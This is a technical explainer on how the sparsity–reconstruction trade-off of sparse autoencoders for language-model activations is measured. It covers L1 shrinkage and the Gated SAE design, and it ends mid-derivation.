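# How the sparse autoencoder sparsity–fidelity frontier moved from 2023 to 2026

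## The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and how it is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates a language model's internal activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An activation is the vector of numbers the language model computes for one token at one site in one layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by analysing their internal computations, train SAEs in the hope that each direction will represent something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or legal vocabulary. An SAE that uses fewer directions per token reconstructs the activation less accurately. Most new SAE designs have aimed to improve this trade-off, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues noted in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark of SAE methods.

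Individual neurons in language models are difficult to use as units of analysis because they often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, although an active feature will then look like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. In one small example, a network with two dimensions represented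 only the two most important of five features when all five were common, but represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. If language models store features this way, a good decomposition needs more directions than the activation has dimensions, with only a few in use for any one token. Whether they do is not settled, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats an SAE's directions as candidate estimates of a model's features, which need further evidence before anyone equates the two.

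### The encoder and the decoder

In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent activations f(x), and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector x has n entries, and the SAE has M latents. M is the SAE's width and is usually many times n. The matrix W_enc has one row per latent. The dot product of that row with x, plus the latent's bias, is the latent's pre-activation, which reflects how strongly x points in the direction that the latent detects. The activation function σ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero. The first SAEs for language models used ReLU, which zeroes negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged, and several later designs differ mainly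 in their choice of σ. A latent is active, or fires, when its value after σ is non-zero.

The matrix W_dec has one column per latent, d_i, so the second equation is just a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Bricken and colleagues tried SAE widths from 512 to 131,072 on activations with 512 entries, and did most of their analysis at width 4,096. If 20 latents fire on a token in the SAE of width 4,096, the reconstruction is a fixed bias vector plus 20 of the 4,096 decoder columns, each scaled by its latent's activation. Some papers subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which doesn't change what the SAE can represent because the encoder bias can absorb the subtraction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same pair of equations.

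### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

Sparsity has one standard measure, L0, the average number of active latents per token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

Here ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of a vector, and 𝔼 is the average over a sample of activations. A lower L0 means a sparser representation. An SAE that uses 30 latents on one token and 50 on the next has an L0 of 40 over those two tokens.

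Fidelity has several measures, and the most direct is the mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore divide it by the error of a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the mean activation x̄. The ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), also called normalized MSE:

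$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction and an FVU of 1 is no better than the mean.

Squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which need not match how much the language model relies on it. Shi and colleagues recount a case, from work by Braun and colleagues in 2024, where an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. A second family of measures gets at reliance by splicing. The researcher runs the language model on ordinary text, replaces the activation at the chosen site with x̂, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The cross-entropy loss (CE), the model's average penalty for giving low probability to the token that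 actually comes next, will usually rise. That rise is the delta LM loss:

$$\Delta\text{LM loss} = \text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)$$

CE(x̂) is the loss with reconstructions in place and CE(x) the loss of the untouched model. Loss recovered puts the same quantity on a percentage scale, with the loss after replacing the activation by zeros, CE(0), as its zero point:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)}$$

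*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of 2.54 for Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. Zeroing the model's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, at layer 20 raises the loss to 19.59. A reconstruction there that raised the loss from 2.54 to 2.71 would have a delta LM loss of 0.17 and a loss recovered of 99%. Zeroing the output of the same layer's MLP (its feed-forward block) raises the loss only to 2.69, so the same 0.17 rise would give a loss recovered below zero. Loss recovered percentages from different sites are therefore hard to compare. At a single site, the choice between the two measures doesn't change the shape of the curves, since each measure is a linear rescaling of the other.

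### Why gradient descent cannot minimise L0

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would change the loss. A count of active latents offers no such slope. Take a latent that fires whenever its pre-activation is above zero, and suppose that the pre-activation is 0.8. Lower the latent's bias until the value is 0.79 and the latent is still active, so the count has not moved. For a general threshold θ_i and pre-activation π_i, the count is

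$$\|f(x)\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$$

where H is the step function, 0 below zero and 1 above it. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the step itself, where the slope does not exist.

Training losses for SAEs therefore mostly take the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

where S is some penalty on non-sparse outputs and the coefficient λ sets its weight. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations. It has a usable slope, but it also pushes down the size of every active latent, a bias called shrinkage. Later methods found ways around this. Some drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents by construction, while others keep the L0 penalty and train with a substitute gradient,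 a straight-through estimator. So researchers judge SAEs on L0 but have often trained them on something else, and part of the room for improvement since 2023 came from that mismatch.

### Drawing a frontier

Each trained SAE gives one point on a plot of fidelity against L0. To get a curve, researchers fix the method and the width, then train one SAE at each of several sparsity settings. They vary λ in methods with a sparsity penalty and K, the number of active latents, in methods that fix that number. The curve of best fidelity at each L0 is the method's frontier at that width.

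In *Jumping Ahead*, a typical case, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared three methods on Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each of three layers, with SAEs of about 131,000 latents. They trained every SAE on 8 billion tokens and measured delta LM loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Such comparisons take a lot of compute. In the earlier work on Gated SAEs, training a single one on the late layers of Gemma-7B took around 47 hours, so a published curve may have only a few points.

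When the vertical axis shows an error (MSE, FVU or delta LM loss), the best SAEs sit towards the lower left. When it shows loss recovered, they sit towards the upper left. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) plots the trade-off for GPT-2 small, where L0 falls and MSE gets worse as λ increases. But at some sites in the Gated SAE experiments, loss recovered did not rise steadily with L0, which the researchers attributed to trouble in training. A frontier shows the best results someone has reached with a given recipe, so better tuning can move it without any new idea.

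### Reading a shift

Suppose that two methods, A and B, have the same width and the same training data. The figures below are invented.

| L0 | FVU, method A | FVU, method B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 160 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Reading across a row gives the vertical shift, the change in fidelity at equal L0. At 40 active latents, B leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, compared with 25% for A. Comparing rows with equal fidelity gives the horizontal shift, the change in L0. B reaches an FVU of 0.25 with 20 active latents, half the 40 that A needs.

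Both statements describe the same gap, but "half as many latents" can sound like a larger advance than "five points of variance". This difference in impression grows as the curve gets flatter, because a small gain in fidelity then corresponds to a large reduction in latents. The Gated SAE paper leads with the horizontal gap, half the active latents for comparable fidelity, while *Jumping Ahead* leads with the vertical one, better fidelity at a given sparsity. Exact matches in L0 are rare, because a method with a sparsity penalty cannot hit a chosen L0 precisely. Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between trained SAEs to compare methods at an L0 of 128.

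In the last row of the table, at 160 latents, A has the lower error, so the curves cross somewhere between 80 and 160 and neither method is better at every sparsity level. B is the better choice for someone who wants very sparse decompositions, and A for someone who can tolerate dense ones. In practice, the effect of sparsity on such comparisons is milder. Karvonen and colleagues found clear gaps between seven methods below an L0 of 100, but most of the methods performed about equally well between 100 and 500. They recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines, before claiming an improvement.

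### What has to match

Two sparsity–reconstruction curves are comparable only if their SAEs have the same width and training tokens, and were trained on activations from the same language model, layer and site.

Width matters most obviously, since a larger dictionary offers more directions and so gets a lower error at the same L0. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of MSE across widths unfair for this reason. They give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with a direction for every possible activation, which could reconstruct everything perfectly using one latent per token. It would have the best score on any frontier plot, but it wouldn't explain anything. Comparing different widths is reasonable when the aim is to match training compute. A Gated SAE takes up to 1.5 times as much compute to train as a plain one of the same width, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the plain SAEs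 dictionaries 50% larger, which put their own method at a disadvantage.

Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as the 0.6 power of its width, so doubling the width requires about 1.5 times as many tokens. If two SAEs are trained on the same number of tokens, the wider one will be further from its best performance.

How hard activations are to reconstruct depends on the model and layer they come from. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same MSE with the same number of active latents. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of diffusion language models (which produce text by filling in masked tokens), found that deeper layers typically needed a larger L0 for comparable fidelity. A curve from an early layer can therefore look better than one from a late layer even when the method is the same.

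Published comparisons often fall short of this standard. Shi and colleagues observe that comparisons of Gated and TopK SAEs differ in whether they match widths, which fidelity metric they use, and how they handle dead latents (those that have stopped firing). Even a well-matched comparison shows only which method reconstructs better. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large open collection of SAEs, reports that there is no consensus on a reliable metric of SAE quality. When Minegishi and colleagues tested whether latents separate the different meanings of a word, plain ReLU did better than JumpReLU and TopK, two methods designed to improve the frontier.

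### The methods by date

- **September–October 2023, ReLU with an L1 penalty:** a plain SAE trained with a cost on the sum of its latent activations, and the usual baseline since.
- **April 2024, Gated:** one part of the encoder decides whether a latent fires, another how strongly.
- **June 2024, TopK:** only the K largest pre-activations survive on each token.
- **July 2024, JumpReLU:** each latent learns its own firing threshold.
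- **2024, BatchTopK:** the average number of active latents is fixed over a batch, so tokens can differ.
- **December 2024, Matryoshka:** nested portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation alone.
- **June 2025, matching pursuit:** the encoder selects latents in successive steps, each fitted to what is left of the activation.
- **August 2025, AdaptiveK:** the number of latents follows the complexity of the input, in *AdaptiveK* (2025).
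- **April 2026, Sparsemax:** an attention mechanism sets the number of latents for each input, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026).
- **June 2026, Rational:** a trainable rational function replaces the fixed σ, in work by Yin and Townsend (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*.
- **July 2026, Expander:** each decoder column has non-zero entries only at a few fixed positions, which saves storage, in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

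## The first L1-trained dictionaries of 2023 and their bias

In autumn 2023, two groups published SAEs for language models, trained with an L1 penalty. In September, Cunningham and colleagues published small SAEs for two open models. On 4 October, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published SAEs trained for much longer on a tiny model of their own. Apart from a difference in scaling, both groups minimised the same loss, the squared error plus λ times the sum of the latent activations.

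### Small dictionaries for Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries. They tied the SAE's weights, making the decoder the transpose of the encoder, so each latent detects and writes the same direction. Tying the weights halves the memory an SAE needs and gives each latent a single direction to interpret. The group expected the encoder and decoder directions to be nearly the same even without tying.

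Each training run made one to three passes over 5 to 50 million activation vectors from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and finished in under an hour on one GPU.

As the group varied λ, L0 and the unexplained variance traded off smoothly. The curve had no "knee", a point beyond which extra latents suddenly stop helping. The group took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into a sparse set of directions, but said that confirming it would need many more experiments. The evidence is also weak because an L1-trained SAE loses accuracy steadily as λ rises even if it uses the right latents (derived below), so the penalty itself could hide a knee. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) later argued that L0 is not a neutral choice along such a curve, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features.

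The reconstructions lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the delta LM loss was ln(40/25), or about 0.47. The increase is equivalent to going from 25 equally likely choices for the next token to 40.

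Dictionaries were harder to train on MLP layers. Many latents never fired on any token in the corpus, and in a dictionary with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret. More latents remained active when the group used separate matrices for the encoder and decoder.

### A one-layer transformer and 8 billion activations

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Training a model this small takes little compute, even on many tokens (they used 100 billion), and each latent's effect on the model's output is close to linear, which makes the latents easier to check. They trained each SAE on about 8 billion MLP activation vectors without repeating any, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used. They judged subjectively that more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret.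 They also periodically re-initialised latents that had stopped firing.

Anthropic's researchers did not tie the encoder and decoder weights. In their trained SAEs the encoder was clearly not the transpose of the decoder, and the difference seemed useful. Three latents in one SAE responded to different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their decoder columns were similar because they represented similar things, but their encoder rows were less similar, which helped keep one latent from firing on another's input. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. Together with the MLP results from Pythia, these findings make a good case for separate matrices, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the untied version as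 their baseline when they introduced Gated SAEs.

Bricken and colleagues measured fidelity by loss recovered. Their main SAE, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP provides. One with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%, but that gain came from a dictionary 32 times as wide, not from a better method. Both figures probably overstate fidelity. The baseline was a transformer with its MLP zeroed out, which they considered especially bad, and in informal experiments they reached similarly high percentages just by training a transformer with a small MLP from scratch.

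They quoted both percentages without an L0, which they showed in a plot against the loss of the spliced model. Each line in that plot joins SAEs with the same λ and different widths, so a reader has to connect points across the lines to see a frontier at one width. They had also looked for a single metric for choosing an SAE, based on the total information in the SAE and its outputs. But it didn't generally track how interpretable or sparse the latents were, and some runs with an L0 in the hundreds scored better on it than much sparser ones. They ended up relying on a mix of reconstruction error, how often latents fired, experiments on toy models, and reading the latents themselves.

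The L1 coefficients (λ) in the two papers are not comparable. Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over the entries of the activation vector but summed the penalty over latents, so the same λ gives the penalty more weight in their loss than in one that sums both.

### Why decoder columns have unit length

Training can reduce the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. If a latent has an activation of 4 and a decoder column of length 1, dividing its encoder weights and bias by 10 lowers the activation to 0.4. Making the decoder column 10 times as long then keeps the product of the two the same. The reconstruction and L0 are unchanged, but the latent's share of the penalty falls from 4λ to 0.4λ. Gradient descent can continue in this direction until the penalty is close to zero and no longer encourages sparsity.

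*Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013), a paper on image models, had already described this scale ambiguity and the remedy, which is to hold every decoder vector at length 1. Both groups did this in 2023. Bricken and colleagues at first reset each vector to length 1 after every training step, which threw away part of the update computed by their optimiser, Adam. They found that removing the part of the gradient that points along the vector before taking each step gave a small but real reduction in the loss.

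When decoder columns have unit length, a latent's activation equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. An SAE can still lower the L1 penalty by making these vectors shorter than the length that best reconstructs the input.

### How the penalty shrinks activations

One latent is enough to show the effect. Let its decoder direction d have length 1, ignore the biases, and suppose that the true activation is x = a·d for some positive strength a. If the latent's activation is f, the reconstruction is f·d and the loss is

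$$\mathcal{L}(f) = (a - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \ge 0$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-2(a - f) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at f = 0.8, where the squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, for a total of 0.36. The correct value, f = 1, has no reconstruction error, but its penalty of 0.4 makes the total loss higher. If a is below λ/2, here 0.2, the formula gives a negative number. ReLU does not allow negative values, so the optimum is zero and the latent stays off.

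The penalty therefore removes weak latents, as intended, but also subtracts λ/2 from every latent that survives. Statisticians call this effect shrinkage and know it from the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients.

A larger λ increases both effects. Take a token with four latents at right angles to each other, with true strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5. These numbers are invented, and the outputs follow from the formula:

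| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output for a true strength of 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output for a true strength of 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Output for a true strength of 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Output for a true strength of 5 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Active latents | 3 | 2 |
| Squared error | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Squared error if the active latents had their true strengths | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Raising λ from 0.4 to 1.0 turns off one more latent and increases the squared error from 0.13 to 0.60. The two latents still active would leave an error of only 0.10 at their true strengths, so the other 0.50 comes from bias rather than from using fewer latents. On a frontier plot, an L1-trained SAE has more error than its active latents would allow, and the gap grows as the SAE gets sparser.

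### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

The formula is only a guide, because real latents overlap and an encoder has to handle millions of different activations with one set of weights. But shrinkage also occurs in trained SAEs. Gao and colleagues tested for it by keeping the decoder and the encoder's selection of active latents fixed, then adjusting the active latents' values to minimise the squared error. In ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the adjustment tended to increase those values.

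In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated this test on a toy model that compresses 32 synthetic features into 8 dimensions. At an L0 of about 4, re-optimising the values raised them by 22.5% and closed 91% of the L1-trained SAE's reconstruction gap. As Bal increased λ from 0.003 to 0.1, L0 fell from 14.7 to 4.4 and the reconstruction loss rose from 0.0031 to 0.0143.

Over the same sweep, the share of the toy model's well-represented features that had a close match in the decoder rose from 15% to 77%. The SAEs with the worst reconstruction recovered the most features, which fits the argument that L0 is not a neutral choice. This check can't be run on a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features.

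For language models, the Gated SAE paper defines a measure of shrinkage called the relative reconstruction bias:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'}\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|\hat{x}/\gamma' - x\big\|_2^2$$

An SAE without this bias has a γ of 1. If multiplying every reconstruction by 1.25 would minimise the error, γ is 0.8. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that γ was below 1 for L1-trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and fell further as they raised λ.

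A simpler check is to divide the length of the reconstruction by the length of the original activation. This overstates shrinkage, because an imperfect SAE produces reconstructions that are shorter on average than the originals even when it has no shrinkage. For example, if its squared error is 20% of the activations' mean squared length, the ratio is about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) when γ is exactly 1.

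### Rescaling the latents after training

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, tried to repair shrinkage in SAEs that were already trained. They started with SAEs of 2,048 latents on the residual stream of each of Pythia-70M's six layers, with an L0 between about 13 and 81. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were only 84% to 89% as long as the original activations.

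Their version of the derivation averages the squared error over the d entries of the activation, so the constant loss is λd/2 instead of λ/2. With their λ of 0.002 and d of 512, this is about 0.51. According to the formula, a feature weaker than this would disappear from the SAE.

For the repair, they inserted a multiplier for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, and then trained some of the parameters further with no sparsity penalty. When those parameters included any part of the encoder, many more latents began to fire, so they dropped these versions. With the encoder frozen, exactly the same latents are active on each token as before. L0 cannot change, and any gain is a purely vertical move on the frontier plot. These are the averages over the six layers:

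| What they trained | Reduction in MSE | Share of the perplexity increase removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original SAE, trained for longer | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Multipliers | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Multipliers and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Multipliers, decoder bias and decoder columns | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The first row rules out extra training as the explanation. The repair also took far fewer tokens than the original training, converging within 20 to 30 million compared with 600 million (six passes over 100 million). At layer 3, where the average token had 45.5 active latents, the full version cut the MSE from 0.0431 to 0.0379 and the spliced model's perplexity from 85.3 to 75.2.

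Still, about three quarters of the perplexity increase remained, and even the full version left the reconstructions in the first five layers 2% to 8% too short. Rescaling was limited partly because the encoder was frozen, so a latent that the penalty had switched off on some token stayed off. Also, one multiplier per latent cannot undo the subtraction of a constant. With λ = 0.4, a latent with true strengths of 0.5 on one token and 2 on another would output 0.3 and 1.8, and restoring the true strengths would mean increasing the first value by 67% and the second by 11%. Bal's refinement could set every value separately and ran on synthetic data with few active features, so its 91% does not show how well a multiplier can work in a language model.

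The corrections only partly support the derivation. At layer 5, weaker latents needed larger multipliers, with a correlation of −0.71 between a latent's multiplier and the logarithm of its strength. When the correction was measured as an amount added instead of a factor, it had almost no correlation with strength (−0.08), as expected if every latent loses the same constant. But latents that fired more often also needed larger multipliers (a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of frequency), although firing frequency should make no difference under the formula. Wright and Sharkey didn't find an explanation for this.

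They also suspected a second bias, regression dilution, which is unrelated to the L1 penalty. Noise in the input of a regression pulls the estimated slope towards zero. A rare latent's encoder picks up proportionally more interference from neighbouring features, so the latent's activations may be too low for this reason as well. Changing the decoder cannot correct this bias because it arises in the encoder.

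Layer 6 also suggests that shrunken activations were only part of the problem. Its reconstructions already had 99.5% of the right length, yet its MSE fell by 12%, the largest improvement of any layer. Some of that gain probably came from improving the directions of the decoder columns. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that training with the L1 penalty produces worse encoder and decoder directions, and they tested this when they built the Gated SAE.

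## Gated autoencoders: deciding which latents fire separately from how strongly

Wright and Sharkey corrected activations after the L1 penalty had shrunk them. Two months later, in April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the SAE itself so that the penalty would no longer shrink activations. They released the design in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, and a revised version appeared at NeurIPS later that year.

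In a plain SAE, one number sets both whether a latent fires and how strongly. The L1 penalty helps select which latents fire but distorts how strongly they do. A Gated SAE therefore uses a separate encoder path for each and applies the penalty only to the path that determines which latents fire.

### The gating path and the magnitude path

The gating path computes a pre-activation for each latent, and the latent is active if this is above zero:

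$$\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

The magnitude path computes how strong each latent should be if it is active:

$$f_{\text{mag}}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The encoder's output is the product of the two:

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0] \odot f_{\text{mag}}(x)$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate affects the output only through these 0s and 1s. The decoder is the same as in a plain SAE.

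Two separate encoder matrices would increase the number of parameters by 50%. To avoid this, the two paths share their directions, and each latent has one learned number, r, that rescales its row:

$$(W_{\text{mag}})_{ij} = e^{r_i}\,(W_{\text{gate}})_{ij}$$

The exponential keeps the multiplier positive. For activations with 512 entries, each latent in a plain SAE has 1,024 weights and a bias. Gating adds only two numbers per latent, the rescaling parameter and a second bias.

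### A loss with three terms

The obvious way to train this encoder is to add λ times the number of open gates to the reconstruction error. This fails for the same reason that gradient descent cannot minimise L0: the gate is a step function, so its weights and bias get no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead penalised the positive part of the gate's pre-activations, and added an auxiliary term:

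$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{\|x - \hat{x}(\tilde f(x))\|_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\|\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x))\|_1}_{\text{sparsity}} + \underbrace{\|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x)))\|_2^2}_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

The reconstruction term trains the decoder and the magnitude path on the SAE's actual output. The sparsity term pushes the gate's pre-activations down. The auxiliary term measures how well those pre-activations would reconstruct x on their own. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate without changing the decoder itself.

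When Rajamanoharan and colleagues posted the preprint on the AI Alignment Forum, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks asked why the auxiliary term was necessary. Rohin Shah, a co-author, answered that without it the gate would get gradients only from the sparsity term, which is lowest when every latent is off. Marks also pointed out that the sparsity and auxiliary terms together are the loss of a plain L1-trained SAE, except that the decoder is frozen. A Gated SAE therefore contains something close to a plain SAE, including its shrinkage, but uses it only to select latents. Marks was still a little dissatisfied, because the gate's pre-activations don't need to give good reconstructions. Rajamanoharan replied that L1-penalised reconstruction was already known to train an encoder to detect which latents should be on, and that better auxiliary tasks might exist.

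In the earlier single-latent example, with a true strength of 1 and λ = 0.4, the gate's pre-activation settles at 0.8, just as a plain SAE's activation would. But the gate only determines whether the latent is on, so the magnitude path can output 1. A latent with a true strength of 0.1 still stays off because it is below λ/2. In the earlier four-latent example, with λ = 1.0, a Gated SAE could keep the same two latents active while reducing the squared error from 0.60 to 0.10.

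The separation is incomplete because the gate and magnitude paths share their directions. The penalty still acts on W_gate, which sets those directions for both paths, but not on the decoder columns, the rescaling parameters or the magnitude biases.

### The gated encoder as a threshold

With shared directions, the two paths reduce to one linear layer followed by a threshold. Consider one latent, leave out b_dec, and write ρ for its multiplier e^r. The gate is open when

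$$w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$$

Multiplying by ρ, which is positive, and adding b_mag to both sides gives

$$w_{\text{mag}}\cdot x + b_{\text{mag}} > b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\,b_{\text{gate}}$$

The left side is z, the pre-activation of the magnitude path. The latent therefore outputs z when z is above the threshold θ = b_mag − ρ·b_gate, and zero otherwise (if θ is negative, this is an ordinary ReLU). An earlier paper on adversarial attacks named this function JumpReLU because the output jumps from zero to θ at the threshold.

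A threshold has an advantage over ReLU even when there is no shrinkage to correct. In a toy example from the April preprint, Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider a feature that is present half the time. When it is present, the activation's projection onto the encoder direction averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, other features cause noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A ReLU that starts at 0 gets the strength right but fires on half of the tokens where the feature is absent. Starting it at 1 cuts these false alarms to about 16%, but the output is then the distance from 1, and rescaling only corrects it at one point:

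| Projection | ReLU from 0 | ReLU from 1, doubled | Threshold at 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The jump causes problems for some methods of analysis. Integrated gradients, which estimates a latent's effect by adding up derivatives along a path, misses the jump altogether. Neel Nanda, another co-author, explained on the forum that a function with a jump can have the same derivatives as one without.

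### The benchmark

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and plain SAEs at 28 places in three language models. In GELU-1L, a one-layer model, the SAEs reconstructed MLP neuron activations, as in the work of Bricken and colleagues. In Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, they reconstructed the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output (taken before the attention layer's last matrix), at five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma.

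Most Gated SAEs had 131,072 latents, and most plain ones had 50% more (196,608) so that both kinds took the same compute to train. The SAEs for Pythia's residual stream were smaller, with 32,768 latents for gated and 49,152 for plain, because many latents had died in early runs. Each SAE trained on between 1.2 and 1.6 billion activations.

At many sites, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. These are closely matched pairs from the published results for layer 20 of Gemma-7B:

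| | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L0, plain | 27.8 | 56.8 | 32.6 |
| L0, Gated | 12.3 | 24.4 | 14.8 |
| Delta LM loss, plain | 0.486 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Delta LM loss, Gated | 0.487 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| γ, plain | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| γ, Gated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap in fidelity at similar sparsity is just as large on the residual stream. A Gated SAE with an L0 of 28 raised the language model's loss by 0.25, about half as much as the plain SAE with an L0 of 27.8.

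At least 88% of the latents in each of these SAEs were alive, so the plain ones had the larger working dictionaries. On the residual stream at layer 6, however, 61% of the plain SAE's latents were dead, so it had about 76,000 live latents against the Gated SAE's 128,000. The plain SAE needed an L0 of 25.4 to recover 97.9% of the loss, while the Gated SAE recovered 97.8% with an L0 of 4.3. This nearly sixfold difference in L0 therefore reflects failed training as well as the difference in method. The researchers found latent death unpredictable. They periodically re-initialised latents that rarely fired, which also raised L0 and made it harder to compare settings.

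The results for layer 27, the last layer tested, are hard to interpret. At its MLP output, a plain SAE with an L0 of 20.5 recovered 95.1% of the loss, while a Gated SAE with an L0 of 20.3 recovered 94.1%. This reverses the usual order, but at least 94% of the latents in both SAEs were dead. At the attention output, a plain SAE that used almost no latents "recovered" 121% of the loss. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's training data, which meant that replacing the attention output with its average improved the model's predictions.

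Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap on GELU-1L, because both methods used a learning rate chosen for the plain SAE. Gated SAEs also had a clearly better frontier than plain ones when Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained several kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small.

### Calculating the reconstruction bias

The bias γ is defined by a minimisation, but it has a simple formula. Let c = 1/γ′ be the factor that multiplies every reconstruction. The squared error is then

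$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\,\hat{x} - x\|_2^2 = c^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2 - 2c\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x] + \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best factor, and γ is its inverse:

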